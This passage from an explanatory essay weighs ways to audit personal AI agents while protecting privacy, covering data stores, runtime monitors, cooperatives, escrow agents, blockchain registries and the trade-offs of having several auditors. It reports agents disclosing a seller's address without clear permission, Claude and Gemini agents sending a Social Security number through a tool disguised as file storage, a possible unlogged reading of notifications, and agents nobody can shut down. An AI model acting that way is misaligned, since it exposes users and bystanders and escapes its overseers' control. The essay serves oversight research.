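When users donate their records to an audit, the provider decides what the export contains. Users could depend less on the provider by storing their own data and monitoring their own agents. They could also let a cooperative manage their records, or use a ledger that no single company controls.

### Personal data stores

A personal data store keeps the main copy of a user's address, contacts and preferences in storage the user controls. An agent has to send the store a request whenever it needs data. The best-known design is Solid, in which people keep their data in "pods" and grant or withdraw access.

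*Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents* (Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents around such a store. The agent would read from a "personal knowledge graph", which stores facts as linked items so that different rules can apply to each. The user would set machine-readable rules about who may use a fact, for what purpose and under what conditions. At the time, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, handed control back to the user whenever a page needed a password or card number, which protected the data but meant the user had to type it in.

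In their example, Sam is cooking dinner for Jane, who is allergic to shellfish. His agent finds Thai recipes without shellfish and sends them to her agent, which asks to avoid the ones with coriander. Sam's agent never opens Jane's data store. A bystander with her own agent would therefore have some control over what information other people's agents get about her, though Sam's agent already had the information about Jane's allergy. The keyboard buyer would have had this protection only if he had used such an agent too.

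Bonatti and colleagues suggest that these agents could also audit whether other people and companies used the data as agreed. They don't explain how, and it would be difficult. A data store can record that a supermarket asked about Sam's diet, but not whether the supermarket sold the answer to an insurer. The proposal came out of a research seminar in January 2025, and much of it hasn't been built yet. Its open problems include who is liable when an agent causes harm and when an agent should interrupt its user.

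A store could have helped Matt Robb by releasing his address only after he had accepted an offer. Its log would also have given investigators a record that Meta didn't control. But Robb's address was already in his Marketplace profile, so Muse could have found it without using the store.

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March, lists reasons earlier personal data stores struggled to attract users. People had to host Solid-style pods themselves or find a host, few services worked with the pods, and users had little ability to set permissions in ordinary language. Stores of all kinds also needed people to keep adding data, which most won't do for long. The data went out of date, and something had to choose the few facts each service needed.

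The workshop's organisers think language models make stores more practical, because people can describe their preferences in ordinary sentences and a model can pick out the relevant ones. In their design, a control layer checks each request, returns as little data as possible and adds an entry to a log that the user can inspect. But most current memory systems do this selection with models on a company's servers, so they send private data to that company.

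Commercial incentives are another obstacle. Stanford HAI points out that the platforms best placed to build these stores also gain most from keeping users' data where it is. The GDPR gives people a right to move their data, but the technology to make that right useful doesn't yet exist on a large scale.

### Monitoring an agent from the user's computer

A store's log shows what an agent requested. To see where the data goes next, users need something like *AudAgent*, which monitors an agent as it runs and compares its use of data with the provider's privacy policy.

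AudAgent begins by having four language models read the policy. Each model lists the types of data the company collects, how it collects them, why it uses them, who receives them and how long it keeps them. AudAgent keeps an entry if at least three of the models found it. Suppose each model judges an entry correctly with probability α, independently of the others, and *m* out of *M* models vote for the entry. If the entry was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

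1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2*m* − *M*)).

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this is about 0.94. The true figure is probably lower, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Voting can also discard an important detail that only one model notices. For example, only DeepSeek noticed that the data retention section of OpenAI's policy mentioned data from temporary chats.

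While the agent works, a program called Presidio scans the text that passes between the user, the model and any outside tools. When it finds personal data, AudAgent records where the data came from, whether the task uses it and who receives it. AudAgent matches each item to the policy's general terms, so an email address counts as "contact information". It follows the item from collection to use and disclosure, and raises an alarm if the policy doesn't allow the next step. The user sees the results as a diagram in a web browser and can have AudAgent block violations automatically.

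In one test, a user gave an agent running on Claude some details about a friend called Bob and asked it to find more. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's details, but the user had added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged the agent's search request as a violation because it contained Bob's email address. Bob, who was not using the agent himself, was protected only because his friend had added the rule.

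Another test used American Social Security numbers, which thieves can use to impersonate people. The researchers built agents on four companies' models and asked each one to search the web for the user's number. All four refused. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents used it, and the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation. Only the GPT-4o agent refused, and it wouldn't handle the number with any tool. That is the safest result, but it would annoy someone who wanted to save their own number to a file. Newer models may behave differently.

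AudAgent has a built-in rule that blocks these numbers regardless of the model's output, but it can block only those it detects. On 100 prompts, it found 75% of the personal data, and 14% of its detections were wrong. On 100 harder samples, it found 52%, and 36% of its detections were wrong. Speed is less of a problem. In the published timings, AudAgent added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to a task, after a start-up of nearly four seconds.

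AudAgent assumes that the program controlling the agent runs on the user's device. This suits OpenClaw on a laptop, but Muse and dots run in their providers' clouds, where software on the user's computer can't monitor most of the traffic. AudAgent also estimates how long a company keeps data by checking whether the data reappears while the agent is working. If Bob's email address never reappeared, a company could keep it for ten years and AudAgent wouldn't detect it.

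Compliance with a privacy policy may not protect the user much either. A policy that lets a company use data "to provide and improve our services" permits almost anything an agent does. Users can add stricter rules, but the current version can't handle a condition such as "when you log in". Robb would have needed a condition too, because he wanted buyers to have his address after he accepted their offer.

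Most people probably won't read the results. Bonatti and colleagues note that people often accept all cookies to avoid making detailed choices. Robb could presumably have looked at Muse's audit trail at any time, but he learned of the failed pickup from a summary Muse sent late that night.

Supporters can reply that blocking works even if nobody is checking, and that a few attentive users can expose a fault that affects everyone, roughly as Robb did. Rare faults are harder to find this way, because thousands of users would have to combine their results.

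### Data cooperatives

Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks credit unions could combine them. A credit union is a bank owned by its customers, who elect its board with one vote each. *One of the world’s most cited computer scientists wants cooperatives to be*, an article in the magazine Mutual Interest, describes how he would turn credit unions into data cooperatives.

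A member would tick a box, and the credit union would request copies of the member's data from companies and keep them in a secure "vault". This could solve the problem that many people who agree to donate data never finish the process. Credit unions also have a legal duty to act in their members' interests, but when Greenwood reviewed AI companies' terms for the Loyal Agents initiative, none of those companies had accepted a duty of loyalty.

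Anyone with a question would submit a program, which the cooperative would check against a set of requirements called Open Algorithms. The program would run separately in each member's vault, and only the combined answer would come out. In the article's example, a chef deciding where to open a Greek restaurant might today buy everyone's name and address and look for areas with many Greek surnames. With Open Algorithms, the chef would learn how common Greek surnames are in each area without seeing anyone's name.

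An auditor could use the same method to ask how many members' agents had given out a home address before accepting an offer. If this happened to one seller in 10,000, a cooperative with 100,000 sellers would find about ten cases, usually between 5 and 16. That is enough to show that the fault exists, but too few to measure its rate precisely. American credit unions had about 120 million members in 2019, so a cooperative of this size is conceivable. Pentland expects credit unions to "audit the companies using their members' data".

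The cooperative decides which programs may run, and members influence those decisions by electing the board. Mutual Interest says the checking would be automatic. Software can confirm that a program returns only totals, but somebody still has to judge whether the question the program answers is worth asking and whether the answer could harm a group of members.

Members may have less influence than the voting rules suggest. The article urges readers to stand for credit union boards, partly because so few people attend annual meetings that a small group can gain real power. An AI company's supporters could gain power the same way. The article also reports a plan to add the necessary software to credit unions' systems "without them knowing", which seems inconsistent with the aim of democratic control.

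Vaults containing millions of people's emails would also attract thieves. Many credit unions share software through regional associations. Pentland sees this as a way to introduce data cooperatives quickly, but one flaw in the shared software could affect many vaults. The cooperative would still depend on the provider for complete records, and its members might differ from other users, as data donors do.

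### Escrow agents

A cooperative that approves questions has to see them first, but an auditor may not want to reveal a test before running it. The cooperative also may not know whether an answer is safe to release until it has seen the answer. In *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, a report for the non-profit foundation RadicalxChange, Henderson and Prewitt (2023) propose giving the decision to a neutral third party, called an escrow agent.

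Henderson and Prewitt's "data coalitions" resemble Pentland's cooperatives, but place more emphasis on how rarely data is about one person. Someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing company learns about their ancestry, but may expose relatives who wanted privacy. The same sample could help medical researchers find better treatments and help insurers discriminate against people with similar genes. Whether sharing it seems good or bad depends on how many of these people you consider. Henderson and Prewitt therefore want groups rather than individuals to decide how such data is used. A person could join several coalitions with different purposes.

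They illustrate the escrow agent's job with Charlie, who is visiting Chicago and wants to know where to go on Saturday night. His AI model knows he loves sugary drinks, which he wants to keep private. A coalition has data on the city's bars and restaurants but allows its use only to support healthy choices. The best answer for Charlie is a place called Sweet Tooth. If he saw the answer before the coalition decided whether to release it, the coalition could no longer withhold it. If the coalition saw both his question and the answer, it could guess his secret. The escrow agent therefore sees everything inside a secure enclave and decides whether to release the answer.

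An escrow agent could be a person or a program. In an audit of Muse, it would check that the auditor's question was reasonable and that the answer didn't expose a seller or buyer. It would not tell Meta what the test was. It would have to keep a tamper-proof log of its decisions, which a regulator or another escrow agent could inspect.

Henderson and Prewitt would also let escrow agents inspect AI models to see what data the models use and whether they behave in line with public values. An escrow agent could refuse to supply coalition data to a company that didn't document its model properly. Embedded evaluators have no comparable power over the companies they examine.

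The scheme would give a lot of power to whoever acts as escrow agent. Henderson and Prewitt recommend giving the role to civil society organisations that hold no data themselves, and name the Open Data Institute and MyData Global as candidates. They also want common rules for escrow agents, because powerful companies could otherwise choose the most lenient agent.

Coalitions could also gain too much control over their own members. To discourage leaks, Henderson and Prewitt suggest a cryptographic method that lets a coalition give one member, Alice, a proof that convinces nobody else. The coalition proves the statement "Either X is true, or I am Alice". Alice knows that she didn't make the proof, so X must be true. If she shows it to Bob, he can't rule out that she made it herself. This would help keep private logs from spreading, but it would make it harder for a member to expose a fault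 that the coalition wanted to keep quiet, whereas Robb could publish his screenshots without anyone's approval.

Neither Henderson and Prewitt nor Mutual Interest gives an example of a cooperative, coalition or escrow agent auditing an AI agent. Pentland says the software and the law are ready and that his plan needs "a couple of examples" to show how it would work. Henderson and Prewitt are less optimistic and concede that coalitions have struggled to gain momentum without government support.

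### The ETHOS framework

Some researchers would rather not rely on any one organisation. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers copy and update by an agreed procedure, so no single operator can quietly change an old entry. It can also hold smart contracts, programs that act automatically when certain conditions are met.

In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) combine these tools in a framework called ETHOS. They worry that a central regulator could become too powerful, exclude marginalised people or fall under the influence of the companies it regulates.

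ETHOS starts with a worldwide registry in which every agent has a digital identity linked to its test results and certificates. Services called oracles add information from outside the ledger, such as performance records and users' feedback. Participants called validators check this information and have to deposit digital tokens, which they can lose if they approve false data.

The registry places each agent in one of four risk tiers, based on its independence, the complexity of its decisions, its ability to adapt and the effects it could have.

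| Risk tier | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare agents, mass surveillance | A complete ban |
| High | Medical diagnosis, court decisions, financial management | Strict oversight, audits and continuous monitoring |
| Moderate | Workplace tools, education, customer service | Disclosure to users, privacy compliance and checks for bias |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices, recreation | Self-certification and basic compliance |

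Muse would probably start in the lowest tier, where Meta could certify its own agent. Self-certification might suit an assistant that sets reminders, but Muse can send email and spend money. Chaffer and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that exceeds its limits and makes a costly payment by mistake, and suggest that users could insure against this. ETHOS could move an agent to a higher tier if its record got worse, but somebody would first have to notice and report the faults.

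Enforcement under ETHOS is mostly automatic. An agent that meets the standards receives a non-transferable certificate. If the ledger shows a breach, a smart contract can withdraw the certificate, impose a penalty or stop the agent from operating. This would be much faster than a regulator, but mistakes would also take effect just as quickly. Even an accurate AI auditor raises mostly false alarms when faults are rare, so a contract that acted on every flag would mostly punish agents that had done nothing wrong. ETHOS allows for human review when necessary, and most flags for rare faults would need it.

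Users could file complaints on the same platform. Independent verifiers with good reputations would check the ledger's records, and a smart contract would then pay compensation or restrict what the agent can do. Chaffer and colleagues expect the permanent record to eliminate disputes over the facts. In Robb's case, the record could show which permissions he gave and when, but it couldn't resolve his disagreement with Meta about what those permissions meant.

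Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested ETHOS and that some of its parts may not work together. They recommend pilot programmes in particular industries, such as finance.

### What a tamper-proof log can prove

A log doesn't need a blockchain to reveal tampering. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software from Quadri's company, Veldt Labs, that keeps its records in an ordinary database. The software, also called KYA ("Know Your Agents"), is designed for businesses, such as a bank that uses several agents to process loans. It stores the prompts an agent received, its responses and the tools it used.

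KYA gives each record a code, calculated from the record itself, the previous code and a secret key:

*h*ᵢ = *H*_K(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ record*ᵢ*).

The function *H*_K uses the key *K* to turn any text into a short code, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone without the key changes an old record, the record no longer matches its code.

However, the operator holds the key, so it could change a record and recalculate every code after it. Quadri includes log rewriting by the operator among the threats KYA should detect, but also assumes that the operator holding the key is trustworthy. He says that in the first version only the operator can verify the records, and that a later version could have an outside service vouch for them.

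The operator could solve much of this problem by publishing the latest code every hour somewhere it can't be altered. A blockchain would work, but so would the websites of three universities. If Meta had done this on the evening of the keyboard sale, then when Robb later disputed what he had permitted, an investigator could have confirmed that nobody had altered the log since that night.

A tamper-proof log shows that nobody has changed the records, but not that they are complete or that the agent did no harm. It would preserve the false statement "Yep I'm here!" unchanged, and it would look intact even if Muse had read Jason Aten's Mac notifications without recording it.

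ETHOS offers two partial answers. Oracles could compare an agent's records with other evidence, such as a bank's record of a payment. This helps if the evidence is independent, but five oracles reading the same Meta log would all miss an event that the log omits. The agent could also run inside a secure enclave that records each action as it happens, but the enclave would record only the actions that pass through it.

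KYA tries to identify harm by giving every agent a trust score. The score starts at 50 out of 100 and falls by 10 for a data leak or 3 for trying to use an unapproved tool. If an agent delegates a task to another agent that misbehaves, the delegating agent loses the points instead. This could be useful for dots, which can delegate work. But KYA has to recognise a leak before it can deduct points. Quadri reports that it detected 89% of 1,200 simulated attacks, so it missed about 130. Robb's agent wasn't under attack, and its mistake may be harder to recognise.

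### Permanent records and the right to deletion

ETHOS would record the information behind every decision, including raw data such as medical records, in entries that nobody can change. For a personal agent, this could mean putting Robb's address and the buyer's messages on computers around the world. The GDPR gives people the right to have their data deleted in many circumstances, but nobody could delete it from such a ledger. Chaffer and colleagues present ETHOS as a complement to the GDPR, but they don't explain how it would handle a request for deletion.

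The usual solution is to keep the data elsewhere and put only a short fingerprint of it on the ledger. Anyone who later receives the data can check that it matches. If the user asks for deletion, the provider deletes the data and leaves the fingerprint.

A fingerprint can still reveal data that is easy to guess. Someone with a list of every address in Toronto could calculate a fingerprint for each and see which one matches Robb's. Adding a long random number to the record before calculating the fingerprint prevents this. The provider can then delete the number along with the record, leaving a fingerprint that reveals practically nothing.

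Deletion also removes the evidence, so an auditor who arrived a month later would have nothing to examine. A provider could keep a zero-knowledge proof that the log had passed a particular test, but the auditor couldn't use it to check for anything that nobody had thought to test before the deletion.

### Rules built into the technology

Hu and Rong (2026) are interested in shared ledgers for a different reason. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, they ask how anyone could govern an AI system that has no identifiable operator or whose operator can't stop it.

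Hu and Rong's main example of a system that can't be stopped is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. Hu and Rong also describe Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents. They write that even the people who launched these agents can't inspect them or shut them down.

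Hu and Rong propose building rules into the technology that agents depend on, because telling someone to obey a rule does little in these cases. They compare this to a barrier in the middle of a road, which stops a car whether or not the driver knows the law. A computing network could, for example, limit the resources an agent can use or block agents that can't be inspected.

Ordinary law can still have some effect on a program that nobody can remove. Research cited by Hu and Rong found that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because other companies complied with them.

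The argument for governing by protocol is weaker for today's personal agents, because Meta can change Muse or switch it off, and someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop can stop it. But a built-in rule could still have prevented the keyboard incident. Marketplace could keep the pickup address in a locked field that opens only when the seller personally accepts an offer. Robb's address would have stayed private whether Muse had misread his permission or he had misunderstood the setting. This wouldn't need a blockchain, though it would inconvenience sellers who want to share their address earlier.

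Hu and Rong warn that people who write such rules could gain power without being accountable to anyone. They set four ethical conditions for this kind of governance: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. For the locked address field, these could mean asking who had the authority to introduce it, whether a seller can challenge it, whether everyone can see how it works, and whether one party can impose it on the rest. If Meta introduced the field by itself, the field might be transparent, but it would be hard to meet the conditions of legitimacy and non-domination.

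### Who votes on the rules?

ETHOS would put such decisions to a vote in a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members make decisions through a blockchain. Developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists and users could take part.

In many DAOs, people with more tokens have more votes. Hu and Rong list the known problems: rich members can dominate, few people vote, and those without tokens have no say. If the holders of only 10% of the tokens vote, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the total can decide the result. A large AI company could probably afford to buy that many tokens.

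Chaffer and colleagues would give more weight to experts and to people with a good reputation in the system. This would make it harder to buy a decision, but someone would have to decide who counts as an expert. Validators with good records could also gain more votes, which would help the earliest members stay in control.

A cooperative avoids some of this by giving each member one vote, though it can also have low turnout. Neither arrangement would help the keyboard buyer much, since he had no tokens and may not have belonged to any cooperative. He could complain to a privacy regulator without buying tokens or joining a cooperative.

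## Do many auditors protect people better, and what does that cost in privacy?

Each kind of auditor is likely to miss something. A regulator may not know which records to ask for, an evaluator inside an AI company may have no access to customers' data, and a university may get only the data users choose to donate. If several auditors check the same agent, one may notice what the others miss. But when the evidence is somebody's inbox, each new auditor may hold another copy that can leak.

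### What a second auditor adds

If only one body checks an agent, a company that wants a favourable verdict has to influence only that body. Influencing a regulator, a university and a consumer group with different funders is harder. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole, arguing that no single entity should be in charge. It credits America's success to checks and balances more than to the quality of its presidents.

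Auditors also know different things. By planting fake secrets, Dragos's security researchers discovered that thieves were copying customers' prompts, which a lawyer could not have learned from reading the provider's terms. Ordinary users can find faults too. Zhong, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, describe how users helped to expose flaws in Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm, the image labeller ImageNet Roulette and the picture generator Portrait AI. Those users could see the faults in the pictures, so nobody had to read private messages, but an agent's behaviour is much harder to see from outside.

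A second auditor may succeed where the first failed, even when their skills are similar. Imperial College's specialists couldn't identify anyone from Anthropic's summaries of user conversations, but Annamalai and colleagues later found that such safeguards can still leak private facts.

If five auditors work independently and each has a 0.3 chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.83. The 0.3 figure is illustrative, as are the other probabilities below.

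But auditors who rely on the same evidence aren't independent. If Jason Aten was right that Muse read his Mac notifications, and Meta's log has no trace of it, neither one auditor nor five could find the fault by reading that log. A partly complete log also limits them. If it records half of all faults and each auditor spots 60% of the recorded ones, each has a 0.3 chance of finding a given fault. Five auditors together have a chance of only 0.49, and adding more could never raise it above 0.5. Two auditors with separate evidence and the same 0.3 chance each would do slightly better, at 0.51.

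A new source of evidence can therefore be more useful than several new auditors. One is starting to emerge for payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. The merchant, its bank and the customer's bank can each recognise that an agent made the payment. An auditor could compare their records with the provider's log, though this wouldn't reveal what the agent told a buyer.

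Five AI auditors that run on the same model may also misread a message in the same way, and auditors can mislead one another. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive, hostile AI agent joined a debate among several others and cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. It would be sensible to have each AI auditor record its verdict before seeing the others'.

Comparing two auditors' results can also show roughly how many faulty tasks both have missed. For example, one auditor finds 30 faulty tasks in a set of records and another finds 20, including 6 that the first also found. The first auditor therefore found 30% of the second's list. If the two worked independently, the first auditor's 30 are probably about 30% of all the faulty tasks, which puts the total near 100. Together they found 44, so both missed about 56. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly.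 The estimate will be too low if some faults are easy for both auditors to spot, and it can't include faults that the records omit.

### What each extra copy costs

Suppose every auditor keeps a full copy of the records and has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. With ten independent auditors, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If they keep their copies for five years, it rises to 64%.

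| Auditors with a full copy | Chance that at least one finds the fault | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 51% | 4% |
| 5 | 83% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |

The second auditor adds 21 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault and the tenth adds about 1, while each adds nearly 2 points to the chance of a breach. The tenth auditor may still do more good than harm, because if an auditor finds a fault, Meta may fix Muse for millions of people, whereas a breach affects only those whose records the auditors held. But the fault may be minor, and a breach could expose someone's entire correspondence.

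The holders may not be independent either. If all ten store their copies with one cloud company, a single flaw could expose every copy.

Data can also leak without a break-in. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app on Facebook to collect data through his own company. About 300,000 people installed the app, and Facebook's rules at the time let it collect their friends' data too. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook estimated that the consultancy may have received data on up to 87 million people, nearly 300 for every person who installed the app.

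Facebook's rules prohibited Kogan from passing on the data. When Facebook learned in 2015 that he had done so, it demanded that the data be deleted and accepted assurances that it had been. In 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed.

An agent's log resembles Kogan's data in that a few willing users can expose many bystanders. A contract that forbids an auditor to share the log gives those bystanders little protection once a copy is out. Kogan wasn't auditing Facebook, though, and an ethics board today would probably ask hard questions about an app like his. The scandal also made work harder for later researchers, because it led to the FTC privacy settlement that Facebook cited when it suspended the accounts of researchers at New York University.

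### Does splitting the data help?

Giving each auditor only part of the data would limit the damage from any one breach. If ten auditors hold 3,000 tasks each, a breach at one exposes 3,000 tasks instead of 30,000. But a breach is about nine times as likely with ten auditors, so the average number of exposed tasks is about the same as with one auditor who holds everything.

The drawback is that rare faults become much harder to recognise. A single disclosed address might look like an accident, so imagine an auditor who wants to see three cases before reporting a pattern. If the fault occurs in one task out of 10,000, a sample of 30,000 contains three cases on average. The probability of seeing exactly *k* cases when the average is λ is approximately

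e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

If the expected number of cases is λ = 3, the chance of seeing at least three is 1 − e^(−3)(1 + 3 + 4.5), or 58%. For an auditor with 3,000 tasks, λ is 0.3 and the chance is only 0.36%. The chance that at least one of the ten auditors sees three or more is about 4%.

Yet the ten auditors together have the same tasks as the single auditor had. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them has seen a case, but an auditor who sees only one may dismiss it as a one-off. If they add up their counts, the chance of reaching three cases returns to 58%. Secure multi-party computation would let them do this without revealing their individual counts or sharing their logs.

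| Arrangement | Chance of recognising the pattern | Chance of a breach in a year | Tasks exposed in a typical breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor holds 30,000 tasks | 58% | 2% | 30,000 |
| Ten auditors each hold a copy of the same 30,000 | 58% | 18% | 30,000 |
| Ten auditors hold 3,000 each and work separately | 4% | 18% | 3,000 |
| Ten auditors hold 3,000 each and add up their counts | 58% | 18% | 3,000 |
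| Ten auditors send questions to one protected copy | 58% | 2% | 30,000 |

The auditors can add up their counts of a fault only if they all define it the same way. If one counts every address sent before a sale and another counts only addresses sent against the seller's instructions, the total means little. They also need to know that they are looking for the same fault. A shared list of single incidents, with the personal details removed, could prompt other auditors to search their own samples for similar ones.

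The table assumes that auditors recognise every case they see, which makes it look useless to give several auditors the same tasks. If each auditor recognises only 30% of cases, one auditor who reads all 30,000 tasks has a 6% chance of recognising three. Five who read the same tasks independently and combine their findings have a 46% chance. This overlap is therefore most useful for faults that take judgement to recognise, such as whether an agent misled a buyer. Auditors also need the most intrusive evidence for these faults.

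The protected copy in the last row looks best because adding auditors doesn't require more copies of the data. A regulator or a cooperative could run it, perhaps inside a secure enclave. But whoever runs it can refuse questions and would be an obvious target for companies seeking influence, so the auditors lose some of the independence that was the reason for having several of them. If noise is added to the answers, the auditors also have to share one privacy budget.

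### The privacy-first objection

Some privacy campaigners think the risk begins when an agent collects the data, before any auditor asks for it. The messaging service Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. An agent on one of those devices can read the messages once the device has decrypted them. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that such access "is an attack vector and that really nullifies our reason for being", according to Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025).

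Her colleague Udbhav Tiwari warned that states could ask technology companies for the data their agents had collected, instead of having to break encryption or install malicious software, according to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, a Romanian account of a Politico report. Gus Hosein, who runs the campaign group Privacy International, said that a thief who steals a phone doesn't get its owner's whole life, but that letting agents in removes the protections that prevent this. Signal wants operating system makers to let apps refuse agents access to their data. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's claims, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa also reported.

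Signal has started blocking screenshots by default to stop agents from reading the screen. This protects people who never agreed to let an agent read their messages. It may also make agents' faults harder to document, since much of what outsiders know about Matt Robb's keyboard sale comes from his screenshots.

These warnings were about agents and the companies that build them. But if governments seek out stored data, an auditor with a copy is one more organisation they can approach.

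### Demands for AI conversation logs

Police and courts already demand records from AI companies. OpenAI publishes how many government requests it receives for content, such as prompts and files, and how many for other details, such as names and payment records.

| Period | Content requests to OpenAI | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
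| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

The figures come from OpenAI's report for late 2024, its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026. Government requests for content grew elevenfold between the first period and the last. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. It reports US national security requests separately and only as a range, 0 to 249. Anthropic received two content requests in the same half-year and provided data for both.

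These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they don't include every conversation that reaches the police. Officers often find the chats on a suspect's phone, according to Sega's *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, a Bulgarian article that relays a Washington Post review. The Post found 12 public court cases in two years that cited chatbot records, and the true number is probably higher.

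The first known US federal warrant to OpenAI for user data came from a child abuse investigation, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025). A suspect had told an undercover agent about specific prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators used them to seek his account. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that used the same prompt. She fears "reverse" warrants, in which investigators start with a prompt and seek the identity of everyone who typed it.

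Google's experience suggests how quickly such requests could grow. Police used geofence warrants to ask Google who was near a certain place at a certain time. Pfefferkorn writes that these grew to over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police need a warrant for such location data (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*), but left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was lawful. Pfefferkorn, writing before the ruling, doubted that it would settle the question for AI prompts.

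Civil courts can order the disclosure of far more people's data at once. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes a copyright case in which a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give lawyers for The New York Times 20 million conversations, after removing identifying details. The court also made OpenAI preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so a court can override a provider's promise to delete data.

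Conversations with an AI system don't have the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer or doctor, according to *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026). Sega reports that a federal judge in New York refused to shield a financial executive's chats with Claude from prosecutors because a chatbot isn't a lawyer. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives content to law enforcement (OpenAI, 2025). In civil cases, OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data where the law allows and it seems appropriate (OpenAI, 2026). A keyboard buyer whose messages were in someone else's log wouldn't be a user, so they might never hear about the disclosure.

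The named cases all involve chatbots. Investigators would probably be more interested in an agent's log than in a chatbot's, because it can show what a person bought, whom they met and what other people wrote to them.

### Does an auditor's copy make this worse?

One reply to the privacy-first objection is that the provider already has the data. I think this is right for most of today's products, though it has limits. Police who want Robb's log can ask Meta, so a second copy at a university gives them little they couldn't already get. Banning audits would leave Meta's copy in place and remove the people checking what Muse does with it.

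An auditor may keep data after the provider has deleted it, or keep it in a country whose police couldn't easily reach the provider. An auditor's copy would add more privacy risk with Meta's planned Muse Confidential VM. If only the user holds the key, that copy could be the only readable one outside the user's control.

The auditor's copy may also have less legal protection. Pfefferkorn argues that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, requires police to get a warrant for prompts and responses. But that law covers companies that provide communication or storage services, so it may not cover an auditor that only received a copy. Investigators might then need only a subpoena, which is easier to get.

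Researchers can't always keep a promise of confidentiality. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay sealed until they died. In 2011, American prosecutors acting on a British request subpoenaed some of the interviews for a murder investigation, and the courts made the college hand over part of the archive.

The best defence is not to have the data, which is what Google eventually chose. An auditor that keeps only the line "address disclosed, no offer accepted" has little to give the police or for a thief to steal. But it can't go back to the conversation if someone disputes the finding, so it would need a way to ask the user for the original.

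### Polycentric governance

Political scientists call an arrangement polycentric when several independent authorities operate in one domain. Britain already oversees Muse this way. The ICO could examine a disclosed address, the CMA could examine a misleading message, and the FCA could examine an unauthorised financial service, each without the others' permission.

Reid and colleagues use the term for agents that meet on the open internet. When one organisation runs every agent, it can set the rules itself, and several organisations can agree on rules for a shared marketplace. But when an agent deals with strangers online, nobody has the authority to give every agent an identity or shut down the dangerous ones. Voluntary systems can verify identities and record reputations, but they cover only agents whose operators choose to take part, and Reid and colleagues describe them as largely immature.

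Their report is mainly about organisations' agents, but some of its warnings also apply to auditors. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. A malicious agent could register under ten names and praise itself, and a company could fund five apparently separate groups that all approve its product. Counting auditors is therefore useless unless the public knows who owns and pays them. The report also recommends shared environments where several organisations test their agents together. Auditors could build a simulated marketplace of this kind and take turns using it, without any real person's data.

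Many authorities may still accomplish little. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) describe AI governance as already polycentric but weak, with no defined centre or hierarchy. They still prefer many institutions to one, provided people lead the audits. They worry that adding layers of software to control other software gradually leaves humans with nothing to decide.

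Having people lead audits conflicts with privacy if they must read users' conversations, since an AI auditor that releases only a verdict exposes less. People could instead let the AI auditor read the conversations, while they choose the standard, test the auditor on invented cases and decide what to do about its findings. When a verdict was in doubt, they would still need to read some real conversations, with the user's permission.

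### Who decides which auditors to trust?

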